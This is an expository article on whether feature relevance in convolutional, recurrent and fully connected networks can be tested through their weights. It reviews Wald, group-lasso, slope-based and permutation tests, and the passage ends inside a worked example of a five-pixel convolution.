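# The link between input features and learned weights in convolutional and recurrent networks

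## Features, parameters and what it means to test one through the other

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into a prediction, such as the name of the object in the image. Its output depends on many numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a set of examples. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network.

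Scientists who train neural networks often want to know which inputs matter, as well as what the network predicts. A radiologist may ask whether one region of the lung bears on a diagnosis, and a geneticist whether a short stretch of DNA affects a gene's activity. Statisticians have long answered such questions by looking at the parameters of a fitted model. If the number that multiplies an input is zero, the input has no effect. Whether this works for a neural network depends on how the network connects its inputs to its weights. In some designs, every input has its own weights. Convolutional networks, which are common for images, and recurrent networks, which are designed for sequences, reuse the same weights across the whole input, so a single pixel or moment often has no weights of its own.

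### One input, one coefficient

Linear regression predicts an outcome Y as a weighted sum of inputs:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

Suppose a linear model predicts the price of a house, Y, from its floor area, X₁, and its age, X₂. Age enters the model only through the coefficient β₂, so saying that age is irrelevant given floor area is the same as saying that β₂ is zero. This is the simplest form of feature-parameter correspondence. A feature is whatever aspect of the input a hypothesis is about. The correspondence holds when each feature has its own identifiable group of parameters, so that a claim about the feature can be restated as a claim about those parameters.

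In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) prove the equivalence for generalized linear models, which also cover yes-or-no outcomes. They call an input irrelevant if the outcome is independent of it once the other inputs are known. In logistic regression, the yes-or-no case, input j multiplies the odds of a "yes" by exp(βⱼXⱼ). If the input is irrelevant, that factor must stay constant as Xⱼ varies, so βⱼ must be 0.

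The proof assumes that Xⱼ still varies when the other inputs are fixed, and the same paper gives a counterexample for when it doesn't. Suppose X₁ follows a normal distribution, X₂ equals 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the odds depend on X₁ + X₂. The coefficient of X₂ is 1, but X₂ adds no information because X₁ determines it. So even in this simple family, the equivalence holds only when no input is perfectly predictable from the others.

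Real data are noisy, so a fitted coefficient is almost never exactly zero, even when the true one is. Researchers therefore need a test to judge whether the true coefficient is zero. The null hypothesis is that the feature has no effect, here β₂ = 0. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one in the data. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis, which means declaring an irrelevant feature relevant, is a Type I error. A valid p-value keeps the probability of this error at or below the threshold. Power is the probability of detecting a relevant feature. A test with low power will miss real effects, so a failure to reject is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant. Researchers who screen thousands of features at once often control the false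 discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those they select.

A zero restriction is the hypothesis that every weight in a stated group equals zero. Regression is the special case where the group has one weight. In a neural network, one input may feed hundreds of weights, and the hypothesis has to cover all of them.

Networks also tend to lack identifiability, the property that only one setting of the parameters produces a given input-output function. Exchanging two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. "The weight from input 3 to unit 1" therefore has no fixed meaning from one training run to the next. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (2019) raises this problem against an earlier randomization test by Olden and Jackson, which relied on an importance score computed from the weights.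 That score may differ between networks that compute the same function. A restriction that sets all the weights leaving one input to zero is more robust, because exchanging units only reorders those weights, and they all remain zero.

### Positions, variables and patterns

In the house-price example nobody has to ask what kind of thing a feature is. Images, time series and DNA offer several candidates.

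| | Image | Time series | DNA sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input position: one place in the input | The pixel in row 3, column 4 | The reading at 3 a.m. | The 200th letter |
| Input variable: a quantity measured at every position | The red channel | Temperature, recorded alongside humidity | The indicator that is 1 wherever the letter is A |
| Pattern: an arrangement of values that can occur at many positions | A vertical edge | A sharp rise followed by a slow fall | A motif, a short sequence that a regulatory protein recognizes |

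Networks usually receive each letter of a DNA sequence as a column of four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The indicator for the letter A is the number for A in that column.

A hypothesis about an input position makes sense only if that position means the same thing in every example. This is true of hourly electricity readings and of brain scans aligned to a common template. In holiday photographs, by contrast, the same pixel can show sky in one picture and hair in the next. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) gives this lack of consistent meaning as the reason importance measures built for tables do not transfer directly to images or time series, at least until a model has learned a better representation of them.

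### What the layers do with their weights

Networks process their input in layers. In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Ghodsi points out in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, that each weight multiplies one input and is used once per prediction. With m inputs and n units, the layer has m × n weights. Course notes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, describe an image network whose first layer has 100 units and three million parameters, which implies about 30,000 inputs, each with 100 weights of its own. The zero restriction from regression still applies, but for each input it now sets 100 weights to zero instead of one coefficient.

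A convolutional layer replaces most of those numbers with a filter, a small set of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. A 3-by-3 filter on a grey image has nine weights and one bias, whatever the size of the image. Reusing the same weights at many positions is called weight sharing. It greatly reduces the number of parameters, but it also assumes that whatever is useful to detect in the top left corner is useful to detect in the bottom right one, which according to the EPFL notes is usually right for images.

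RPI's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, another set of lecture slides, describes such a network as a fully connected one in which many weights are zero and many others are copies of each other. Each pixel still has a list of weights, but its neighbour's list contains the same nine numbers, attached to different outputs. Away from the borders, setting one pixel's weights to zero means setting the whole filter to zero, which removes the input from every other pixel too. artint.info's textbook chapter *8.4 Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that, for a single example, training corrects each filter weight by adding up contributions from every place where the layer applied it. The learned value therefore combines information from the whole image.

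A recurrent layer does with time what a convolutional layer does with space. It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a vector called the hidden state, which summarizes what has come so far. In the basic version the new state at time t is

hₜ = φ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the input at that time, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, φ is a nonlinear function, and W, U and b hold the parameters. The same W, U and b serve at every step, which lets one network handle sequences of any length. The reading at 3 a.m. and the reading at 4 a.m. both enter through W.

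Positions therefore have no weights of their own in either design, but input variables still can. The matrix W has one column for each variable, so temperature has its own column, while a time such as 3 a.m. does not. Likewise, a 3-by-3 filter on a colour picture has 27 weights, nine for each channel, and a researcher could hypothesize that the nine red weights are zero in every filter. Patterns are less closely tied to particular weights. A filter acts as a small template and responds strongly where the input resembles it, so one filter may come to represent an edge or a motif. However, the design doesn't reserve a particular filter for each pattern, and detecting one pattern may involve several filters.

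### Information in the population and use by one network

A feature can matter in two senses. It can carry information about the outcome, beyond what the other features carry, in the distribution the data come from. It can also matter to one trained network, which uses the feature if its prediction changes when that feature changes and the others are held fixed.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a simple example. Let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let Y = ½X₁ + ½X₂. X₂ alone determines Y, so in the population X₁ adds no information about Y once X₂ is known, and the same is true with the two swapped. But the function ½x₁ + ½x₂ does depend on x₁, since it equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0). Both weights are ½, so someone who judged relevance by the weights would call both inputs relevant.

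The problem comes from the point (2, 0), which cannot occur in data where the two inputs are equal. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) excludes such cases by defining a variable as structurally important only if the outcome function depends on it across combinations of inputs that can occur. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the population answer and the functional answer agree when the outcome is an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the inputs and the feature still varies after the others are fixed. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly identical, so that last condition is often close to failing in the image data that convolutional networks are built for.

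Testing a trained network adds a further gap, because the network may have learned something other than the true relationship. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation that plants 32 eight-letter motifs in random DNA sequences of 512 letters. The simulation uses a convolutional network built by hand, with one filter per motif. Sixteen of the motifs affected the outcome, but the network's output depended on only eight of those. It also depended on eight "shortcut" motifs that had no bearing on the outcome. The remaining eight motifs were neither informative nor used.

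In the basic version of that network, every filter is a perfect copy of its motif, so the filters don't show which motifs are informative and which are useless. The output weights show which motifs the network uses, but no weights distinguish the informative motifs it uses from the shortcuts. Making that distinction required fresh data on the outcome. When the paper's test was applied to how strongly each filter responded, it picked out the informative motifs, whether or not the network used them. When it was applied to each filter's contribution to the prediction, it picked out only the motifs that were both informative and in use. Ranking filters by the size of their contribution also selected shortcuts.

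Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, distinguish a feature's intrinsic importance, measured in the population, from its extrinsic importance, measured in a fitted model. They count regression coefficients and the connection weights of neural networks as extrinsic. For one extrinsic method, which compares prediction error with and without a feature, they prove that the two kinds of importance converge if the fitted models approach the best possible predictors fast enough as the data grow. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package, adds a target between these two: how much a learning method relies on a feature over repeated fits, rather than in one finished model. The right target depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a deployed model cares about that model, while *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that biological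 discovery is about the mechanism behind the data and that the particular model is of no interest.

A zero restriction is first a statement about a function. To treat it as a statement about the population, a researcher has to assume that the true relationship has the form of the network, with true weights that training estimates. Linear regression explicitly makes the same kind of assumption, that the relationship is linear.

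### The claim that the correspondence may be lost

Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, list two obstacles to using classical methods on neural networks. Methods such as the Wald test and the likelihood-ratio test use a model's estimated parameters to test a feature. The first obstacle is that the distribution of these estimates is hard to derive, especially for networks with far more parameters than they need. The second is that "the explicit feature-parameter correspondence may be lost", because convolutional networks share weights across pixels and recurrent networks share them across successive states.

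The authors give that point one sentence in a long article, with no worked example or proof. They then move on to their own test, which hides a group of features and compares prediction errors. Others have also turned away from the weights. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) reports that model-agnostic tests, which do not depend on the model's internal design, have become increasingly popular.

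The sentence is hedged with "may", and both of its examples, pixels and successive states, concern positions. It leaves open the cases of a colour channel, which keeps its own weights in a convolutional filter, and a DNA motif that one filter happens to match. The two obstacles are also independent. A recurrent network can have a column of weights used only for temperature, and a statistician may still not know how much those weights would vary from sample to sample if temperature were irrelevant, which a valid p-value requires.

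## A fully connected network: testing the weights attached to one input

The simplest network that goes beyond regression has a single hidden layer, a set of m units between the inputs and the output. With p inputs, it computes

f(x) = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ

hₖ = φ(bₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + … + wₖₚxₚ)

Here bₖ is the bias of hidden unit k, vₖ is its output weight, and φ is often an S-shaped curve such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh.

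The first-layer weights form a table with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. Column j contains all the weights that multiply input xⱼ, namely w₁ⱼ, w₂ⱼ, …, wₘⱼ, and these weights multiply no other input. The zero restriction for input j is therefore that the whole column equals zero. If it holds, xⱼ drops out of the formula.

Researchers have used the weights attached to an input to judge its importance since at least 1991, when Garson proposed a measure based on them. In 2002, Olden and Jackson added a randomization test to show how large a score on Garson's measure could arise by chance. By then, statisticians had also worked out how estimated weights behave in large samples. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, by Horel and Giesecke, credits those results to two 1989 papers by White and lists later tests of input variables by Zapranis and Refenes (1999) and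 by White and Racine (2001).

### The Wald test of a column

McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, apply the Wald test to whole columns. For a single weight, the Wald statistic is the squared estimate divided by its estimated variance. If the true weight is zero, this ratio approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For a column of m weights the statistic becomes

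T = ŵⱼᵀ Vⱼ⁻¹ ŵⱼ

where ŵⱼ is the estimated column and Vⱼ is the m × m matrix of its estimated variances and covariances. Inverting Vⱼ gives imprecise weights less influence and allows for errors that move together. In ordinary fitting, T would have m degrees of freedom, one for each weight.

McInerney and Burke train their networks with weight decay, a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty pulls weights towards zero and makes the estimates more stable. It also means that a weight can't vary freely, so it should count as less than one full degree of freedom. To find out how much less, they use the information matrix J, which measures how sharply the data determine each parameter, and compute

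A = (J + 2λI)⁻¹ J

where I is the identity matrix. The effective degrees of freedom for column j are the sum of A's diagonal entries for the weights in that column. If J were diagonal, a weight with information i would count as i/(i + 2λ). At λ = 0.01, the value in their main simulations, a weight with information 100 counts as 0.9998 and one with information 0.02 counts as a half.

McInerney and Burke's running example predicts the medical expenses of 1,338 people with health insurance. A network with two hidden units had a typical prediction error of about $4,600, compared with $6,100 for linear regression. Each input has two weights, one for each hidden unit, and testing them separately can mislead. For sex, one weight was significant at the 5% level, but the two weights tested together were not (p = 0.10). For body mass index, one weight was 3.49 and the other was 0.02 and not significant,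 but together they had a p-value below 0.001. Whether an input is significant can also depend on the size of the network. Age was significant with two, three and five hidden units, but not with four.

To check the test's error rates, they generated data from networks whose true weights they knew. Each network had six inputs, of which either five or three were relevant. They created 1,000 datasets for each combination of settings and started training from ten random points each time, because training can get stuck in a poor solution. The table gives the share of datasets in which one irrelevant input wrongly tested as significant, for which the target is 0.05.

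| Relevant inputs | Hidden units | 500 observations | 1,000 observations | 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.489 | 0.320 | 0.299 |

Five of the six rows are close to the target. In the last row, the test raised a false alarm in 30% to 49% of datasets, and the rates for the other two irrelevant inputs were about as high. Power was rarely a problem. With 1,000 observations, the test found the weakest relevant input in at least 99.6% of datasets.

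McInerney and Burke conclude that the test fails when hidden units outnumber relevant inputs. Their table supports this only in part, since the error rate stayed near 5% with six hidden units and five relevant inputs, and with four hidden units and three relevant inputs. They recommend a hidden layer no larger than the input layer, but the network that failed met that condition, with six inputs and six hidden units. A researcher using the test to find the relevant inputs also doesn't know in advance how many there are. The simulations were also favourable to the test because the fitted network had the same number of hidden units as the one that produced the data.

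### Different weights, same function

The Wald test assumes that the column of weights has one true set of values, which training estimates with some error. However, many settings of the weights can produce the same function.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Reordering the hidden units only reorders the entries in each column. Tanh units also allow a sign flip, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a unit's bias, incoming weights and output weight leaves its contribution unchanged. A network with m units therefore has 2ᵐ × m! equivalent versions, which is 8 for two units and 46,080 for six. McInerney and Burke had to reorder units and flip signs to match every fitted network to the true one before they could evaluate their tests of single weights. Reordering and sign flips both leave a zero column at zero. Reordering also leaves T unchanged, because it reorders the rows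 and columns of Vⱼ along with the weights.

Redundant units cause more serious trouble. Consider a network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = v·tanh(wx), and suppose the input has no effect. The network can represent this with w = 0 and any v, or with v = 0 and any w. The slope of the prediction with respect to w is

∂f/∂w = v·x·(1 − tanh²(wx))

which is zero whenever v is zero. At v = 0 the data contain no information about w, so training may leave w at 5 or −3 even though x is irrelevant. Standard large-sample theory requires a single true value, at least locally, and a likelihood that falls away from it in every direction. Here the likelihood is flat along an entire line.

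A likelihood-ratio test has the same problem. It fits the network with and without the input and compares how well the two versions explain the data. Horel and Giesecke note that the usual chi-square distribution applies if the full model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true function. But a network with a redundant unit can meet that condition and still not follow the chi-square distribution. If the true v is zero, training can use any value of w to find the curve that best matches the noise. The improvement in fit is then the largest of many chance improvements, so it tends to exceed what the chi-square distribution predicts.

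McInerney and Burke saw a related failure in their covariance matrices. A valid covariance matrix must be positive definite, which in particular rules out negative variances. Without weight decay, the matrix for the network with six hidden units and three relevant inputs met this requirement in only 30% to 46% of datasets. More data didn't help, as the figure was 34% with 5,000 observations. Weight decay raised it to between 96% and 99% but didn't make the p-values correct, since the false alarm rates of 30% to 49% come from networks trained with weight decay.

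Redundancy also breaks the logical link between the column and the feature. A zero column is sufficient for irrelevance, but it isn't necessary, because the effects of two hidden units can cancel. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and three hidden units:

f(x) = tanh(2x₁ + x₂) − tanh(2x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₂)

The column for x₁ is (2, 2, 0), but the first two terms cancel, so the output is tanh(x₂) and does not depend on x₁. Another network with the column (0, 0, 0) computes the same function, so no amount of data could show which column is the true one.

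*Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) uses a condition called irreducibility to rule out such cases. A network is irreducible if every hidden unit has a nonzero output weight and at least one nonzero incoming weight, and no two hidden units have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other. For one hidden layer of tanh units, earlier theorems show that an irreducible network has the fewest units that can produce its function, and that the only other networks of the same size with that function are its reordered and sign-flipped versions.

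In an irreducible network, the output is therefore independent of xⱼ if and only if column j is zero. Suppose the output doesn't depend on xⱼ. Replacing column j with zeros then leaves the function unchanged and adds no units, so the new network must be a reordered or sign-flipped version of the original. Neither operation can make a nonzero column zero, so column j must already have been zero. But irreducibility depends on choosing the right number of hidden units. If five units are enough to produce the true function and the researcher trains ten, the equivalence no longer holds.

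### Selecting inputs by shrinking their columns

Group lasso offers a way to choose inputs without computing p-values. Training minimizes the prediction error plus

λ(‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … + ‖wₚ‖)

where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of column j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Weight decay penalizes the square of the length, so its pull fades as a column shrinks, and columns end up small without reaching zero. The pull of group lasso stays constant all the way down, which can set an entire column to exactly zero. The ordinary lasso, which penalizes the absolute value of each weight, can also produce zeros, but it scatters them across the table. An input with one surviving weight is still in the model.

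Dinh and Ho use an adaptive version with two rounds of training. The first produces a preliminary length for each column. The second divides each column's penalty by that length raised to a power, which was 2 in their experiments, so inputs that looked useless in the first round are penalized much more heavily. For example, a preliminary length of 0.1 multiplies a column's penalty by 100, while a length of 2 divides it by 4.

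They prove that this procedure is selection-consistent, meaning that the probability that it keeps all the relevant columns and sets all the others to zero approaches one as the sample grows. The proof covers networks with one output and one hidden layer of tanh units, and it assumes that the true network is irreducible and has the same size as the trained one. It also assumes that the inputs have a positive, continuous density on their domain, which excludes perfectly correlated inputs.

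*Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) removes the requirement that the network be irreducible. The argument starts from two facts that hold for every weight setting that produces the true function. First, the columns of relevant inputs have at least some fixed minimum length, because otherwise the function couldn't depend on those inputs. Second, replacing the irrelevant columns with zeros leaves the function unchanged. In the cancelling example above, the columns (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0) give the same predictions, but the first has length 2.83 and the second has length 0. Both fit the data equally well, so the penalty, which is smaller for the zero column, decides between them.

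This theorem applies to networks of any fixed depth if the inputs enter through ordinary weighted sums and the later layers use analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal their own power series. Tanh qualifies, but the widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. The paper includes convolutional networks among those covered, but the proof requires setting one input's column to zero without changing the others. A convolutional first layer doesn't allow that, because its columns share their weights. The result therefore applies to a convolutional network that has a layer with unshared weights between the input and the convolutions, but not to one that applies its filters directly to the pixels.

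In simulations, Dinh and Ho used networks with 50 inputs, ten of them relevant, and three hidden layers of 20 units each. With 5,000 observations, the adaptive method chose exactly the right inputs in 63 of 100 datasets. Plain group lasso never did, because it kept irrelevant inputs. When the adaptive method was wrong, its errors were mostly dropping relevant inputs. Selection can also vary between runs on the same data. In 100 runs on a survey of married and divorced people in Turkey, Dinh and Ho's earlier method selected five of the 54 statements more than 75 times each, and each of the others fewer than 50 times.

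Selection consistency describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, so it doesn't bound the Type I error or the false discovery rate at any finite sample size. The procedure also produces no p-value. Other researchers have nevertheless applied the same penalty to the inputs of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

### Testing the slope of the function

Horel and Giesecke avoid the ambiguity of the weights by testing the function. If input j is irrelevant, the true function f₀ is flat in that direction, so its partial derivative with respect to xⱼ is zero everywhere. Their null hypothesis is

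λⱼ = E[(∂f₀(X)/∂xⱼ)²] = 0

where E is the average over the distribution of the inputs. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. In linear regression the slope is the constant βⱼ, so λⱼ equals βⱼ² and the hypothesis reduces to the familiar one. For a network, they replace f₀ with the fitted function and average over the n observations. The slope of a network with one hidden layer is

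∂f/∂xⱼ = Σₖ vₖ · φ′(bₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + … + wₖₚxₚ) · wₖⱼ

A zero column makes every term zero. In the cancelling example, the terms for the first two units add up to zero at every point, so the statistic correctly gives x₁ a score of zero despite its nonzero column. Equivalent networks receive the same score because they have the same slopes.

To turn the score into a test, Horel and Giesecke need its distribution when the input is irrelevant. They let the number of hidden units grow with the sample, so that the network can approximate any sufficiently smooth function ever more closely. The test then concerns the true relationship, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that it has the form of a particular network. Multiplied by a factor that grows with the sample size, the statistic converges to a distribution that, under further conditions, has the form

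B² · (Σᵢ aᵢχ²ᵢ) / (Σᵢ dᵢχ²ᵢ)

The χ²ᵢ are independent chi-square variables, and the constants aᵢ and dᵢ depend on the distribution of the inputs. Horel and Giesecke call this a mixture of chi-squares. B is an upper limit on the size and roughness of the true function. B is unknown in practice, so they estimate it by adding pure noise variables to the inputs and seeing how large a score these receive.

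The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units. The proof requires a limit on how rich the set of possible networks becomes as it grows, as measured by its metric entropy. With one hidden layer and bounded output weights, every network is a weighted combination of simple S-shaped curves, which keeps the entropy within that limit. The best bounds Horel and Giesecke could find for deeper networks were too loose for the proof.

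They tested the method on data from the formula

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1X₇ + noise

with an eighth input that had no effect. Each dataset had 100,000 observations, and the network had 25 hidden units. Over 250 datasets, the test detected all seven relevant inputs every time. A t-test in linear regression reliably found only X₇, the one input with a straight-line effect.

The Type I error was much less satisfactory. Horel and Giesecke computed the reference distribution in two ways. With a truncated version of the sum above, the test declared X₈ significant in 35% of datasets. With an approximation based on 500 randomly generated networks, it never did. A test at the 5% level should produce about 12 false alarms in 250 datasets, so zero suggests that the threshold was too high, although they describe this result as perfect. The excellent power doesn't rule this out,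 because the effects were easy to find. In the fitted network they report, even the weakest relevant input scored about 2,400 times as high as X₈. The experiment shows that the score separates strong effects from none, but not that its p-values are accurate.

Mandel and Barnett, in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, keep the average squared slope as the score but replace its theoretical distribution with a simulated one. They shuffle the values of input j among the observations, which destroys any relationship between that input and the outcome. They then retrain the network and recompute the score. After 500 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as large as the original. The method does not limit the network's depth, but it requires retraining the network 500 times for each input.

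With four independent inputs and 500 observations, the Type I error ranged from 0.024 to 0.056 for networks with one and two hidden layers. In an experiment with eight inputs, the error rose with the correlation between them, from 0.05 when they were independent to 0.09 at an average correlation of 0.13 and 0.32 at 0.60. Shuffling an input breaks its relationship with the other inputs as well as with the outcome. A network trained on the original data can attribute part of a relevant input's effect to an irrelevant input correlated with it. Shuffling removes that correlation, so the shuffled scores are too low for a fair comparison.

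Mandel and Barnett also applied the test to genetic data from 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The test linked the disease to two of three candidate genes and to neither of two comparison genes. Linear regression and a more flexible additive model led to the same conclusions, so the network added nothing to this analysis. But in simulations with abrupt interactions between inputs, the network detected effects that both conventional models often missed.

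Slope-based tests no longer require an input to have its own group of weights, so they can in principle be applied wherever a network has derivatives. This includes testing a single pixel in a convolutional network, although neither paper tests that case.

### Adding a column for every input to a deep network

Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, return to the weights but change the network to make them easier to test. Their model, DeepIn, places a square matrix B in front of a deep network g, so that the prediction is g(BX). Each column of B belongs to one input, and each row defines a weighted combination of inputs, called a representation. Group lasso penalties on the rows and columns remove unnecessary combinations and irrelevant inputs during training.

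The matrix B isn't identifiable. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing B with QB and adjusting g to undo the change gives the same predictions. Multiplying by Q can change the numbers in a column, but it keeps zero columns zero and nonzero columns nonzero, so testing whether a column is zero is still meaningful. Tan and colleagues define a standard version of B by fixing the signs, scale and ordering of its parts. They then prove that, if column j is truly zero, the test statistic is the same whether it is computed from the standard version or from the one found in training. The statistic has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are representations.

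In four simulated settings, power was close to 1, and the Type I error was close to 0.05 for most of the irrelevant inputs that passed selection. But these p-values depend on the selection step. The theory assumes that, in large samples, the penalties identify exactly the right inputs and the right number of representations. This requires every real effect to exceed a minimum strength.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to Alzheimer's disease, using data from 295 participants. They screened 48,157 measurements of gene activity down to 192 before training. They report p-values for 64 genes that the method selected repeatedly, and 50 of the p-values are below 0.05. The test is valid only if the number of representations multiplied by the number of selected inputs is small compared with the sample size. The method kept about 138 representations and 139 genes on average, a product of roughly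 19,000, which is far larger than the sample of 295. Many of the p-values are zero to four decimal places, but a sample of this size cannot support that much certainty under these conditions.

Tan and colleagues also applied DeepIn to small images of handwritten digits and clothing, where it picked out characteristic pen strokes and parts of garments. B doesn't share weights across positions, so each pixel has its own column. In these images the object is centred and fills the frame, so a fixed pixel has a reasonably stable meaning. But B has as many rows and columns as there are pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would need a trillion weights in B alone.

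## A five-pixel convolution worked by hand

In a fully connected network, the weights that multiply one input form a column that no other input uses. A very small convolution shows what weight sharing does to that column. Take a row of five grey pixels, x₁ to x₅, and a filter with three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃. Without padding, which means adding extra pixels at the borders, the filter fits in three places and gives three outputs:

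h₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

h₂ = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + w₃x₄

h₃ = w₁x₃ + w₂x₄ + w₃x₅

A final layer, the readout, combines them using weights of its own:

f(x) = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃

This network has no biases and no nonlinear function, so ordinary algebra gives the exact effect of each pixel.

### The column for pixel 3

The filter's weights form a table with one row per output and one column per pixel:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
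|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |

Six of the 15 entries are always zero, and the other nine are three copies of each filter weight.

The column for pixel 3 contains the whole filter, so setting that column to zero makes all three weights zero and disconnects all five pixels. Each weight multiplies three pixels: w₁ multiplies pixels 1 to 3, w₂ pixels 2 to 4, and w₃ pixels 3 to 5.

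Setting a single weight to zero doesn't isolate pixel 3 either. If w₂ = 0, the outputs become w₁x₁ + w₃x₃, w₁x₂ + w₃x₄ and w₁x₃ + w₃x₅, which still include every pixel. This removes the contribution of whichever pixel is at the centre of each window. The border pixels are a partial exception. Only w₁ multiplies pixel 1, so setting w₁ = 0 removes that pixel, but it also changes how pixels 2 and 3 contribute to the outputs.

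Training mixes the positions in the same way. If the loss for one example is L = ½(f − y)², its derivative with respect to w₁ is

∂L/∂w₁ = (f − y)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃)

The gradient for w₁ has one term for each place where the filter uses w₁. If the three copies of w₁ could differ, the copy in row i would receive only its own term, (f − y)vᵢxᵢ. An example in which only pixel 3 is nonzero changes w₁, w₂ and w₃ in proportion to v₃, v₂ and v₁ respectively, but each of these weights also depends on other pixels in other examples.

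### An irrelevant pixel without a zero weight

Collecting the terms for each pixel gives its effect on the output. The last column uses the filter w = (1, 2, 1) and the readout v = (1, −1, 1).

| Pixel | Effect on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁w₁ | 1 |
| 2 | v₁w₂ + v₂w₁ | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | v₁w₃ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₁ | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| 4 | v₂w₃ + v₃w₂ | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| 5 | v₃w₃ | 1 |

The output is x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅. It does not depend on the middle pixel, x₃, even though none of the network's six weights is zero.

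Effects can also cancel in a fully connected network. There, however, another network with a zero column makes the same predictions, and a penalty such as group lasso can favour it. In this example no such alternative exists. Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks*, show why by treating filters as polynomials. If the filter is w₁ + w₂t + w₃t² and the readout is v₁ + v₂t + v₃t², the coefficients of their product are the five pixel effects:

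(1 + 2t + t²)(1 − t + t²) = 1 + t + t³ + t⁴

The missing t² term corresponds to pixel 3. Any other weights that give the same function must also factor the right-hand side into two quadratics. The right-hand side equals (1 + t)²(1 − t + t²), and the last factor has no real roots, so it can't be factored further. The only alternatives are to rescale or swap the filter and readout, and neither makes any weight zero.

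For other functions, the predictions may not determine even whether a filter weight is zero. The filter (1, 0, −1) with readout (1, 0, −4) gives x₁ − 5x₃ + 4x₅, and so does the filter (1, 3, 2) with readout (1, −3, 2). The hypothesis w₂ = 0 is true only for the first network, although both make identical predictions.

Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2025), in *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, trace this ambiguity to one-dimensional filters that move one step at a time, which allows layers to exchange factors. For two-dimensional images, they prove that almost every function such a linear network can compute determines its filters, apart from rescaling and sometimes the order of the layers. The result covers networks with one filter per layer, each more than one pixel wide in both directions. A filter can therefore be identifiable, in the sense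 that the data determine it almost completely, without corresponding to any particular pixel.

For pixel 3 to be irrelevant, the parameters must still satisfy an equation, v₁w₃ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₁ = 0. This equation combines weights from both layers instead of setting a group of weights to zero. Kohn and colleagues show that two filters of length three can produce every linear function of five inputs, so the equation doesn't limit the effects of the other four pixels.

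Smaller filters can be less flexible. With three pixels, a filter of two weights and a readout of two weights, the pixel effects A, B and C must satisfy B² ≥ 4AC. If the middle pixel has no effect (B = 0), the effects of the outer pixels can't both be positive or both be negative. The network therefore can't represent x₁ + x₃, and a test of its middle pixel would also depend on the signs of its neighbours' effects.

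### When one pixel cannot be irrelevant alone

Now let the filter wrap around the ends of the row, so that pixel 1 follows pixel 5. This adds two outputs:

h₄ = w₁x₄ + w₂x₅ + w₃x₁

h₅ = w₁x₅ + w₂x₁ + w₃x₂

Replace the readout with a plain sum of all five outputs. Every pixel now meets each weight exactly once, so

f(x) = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)

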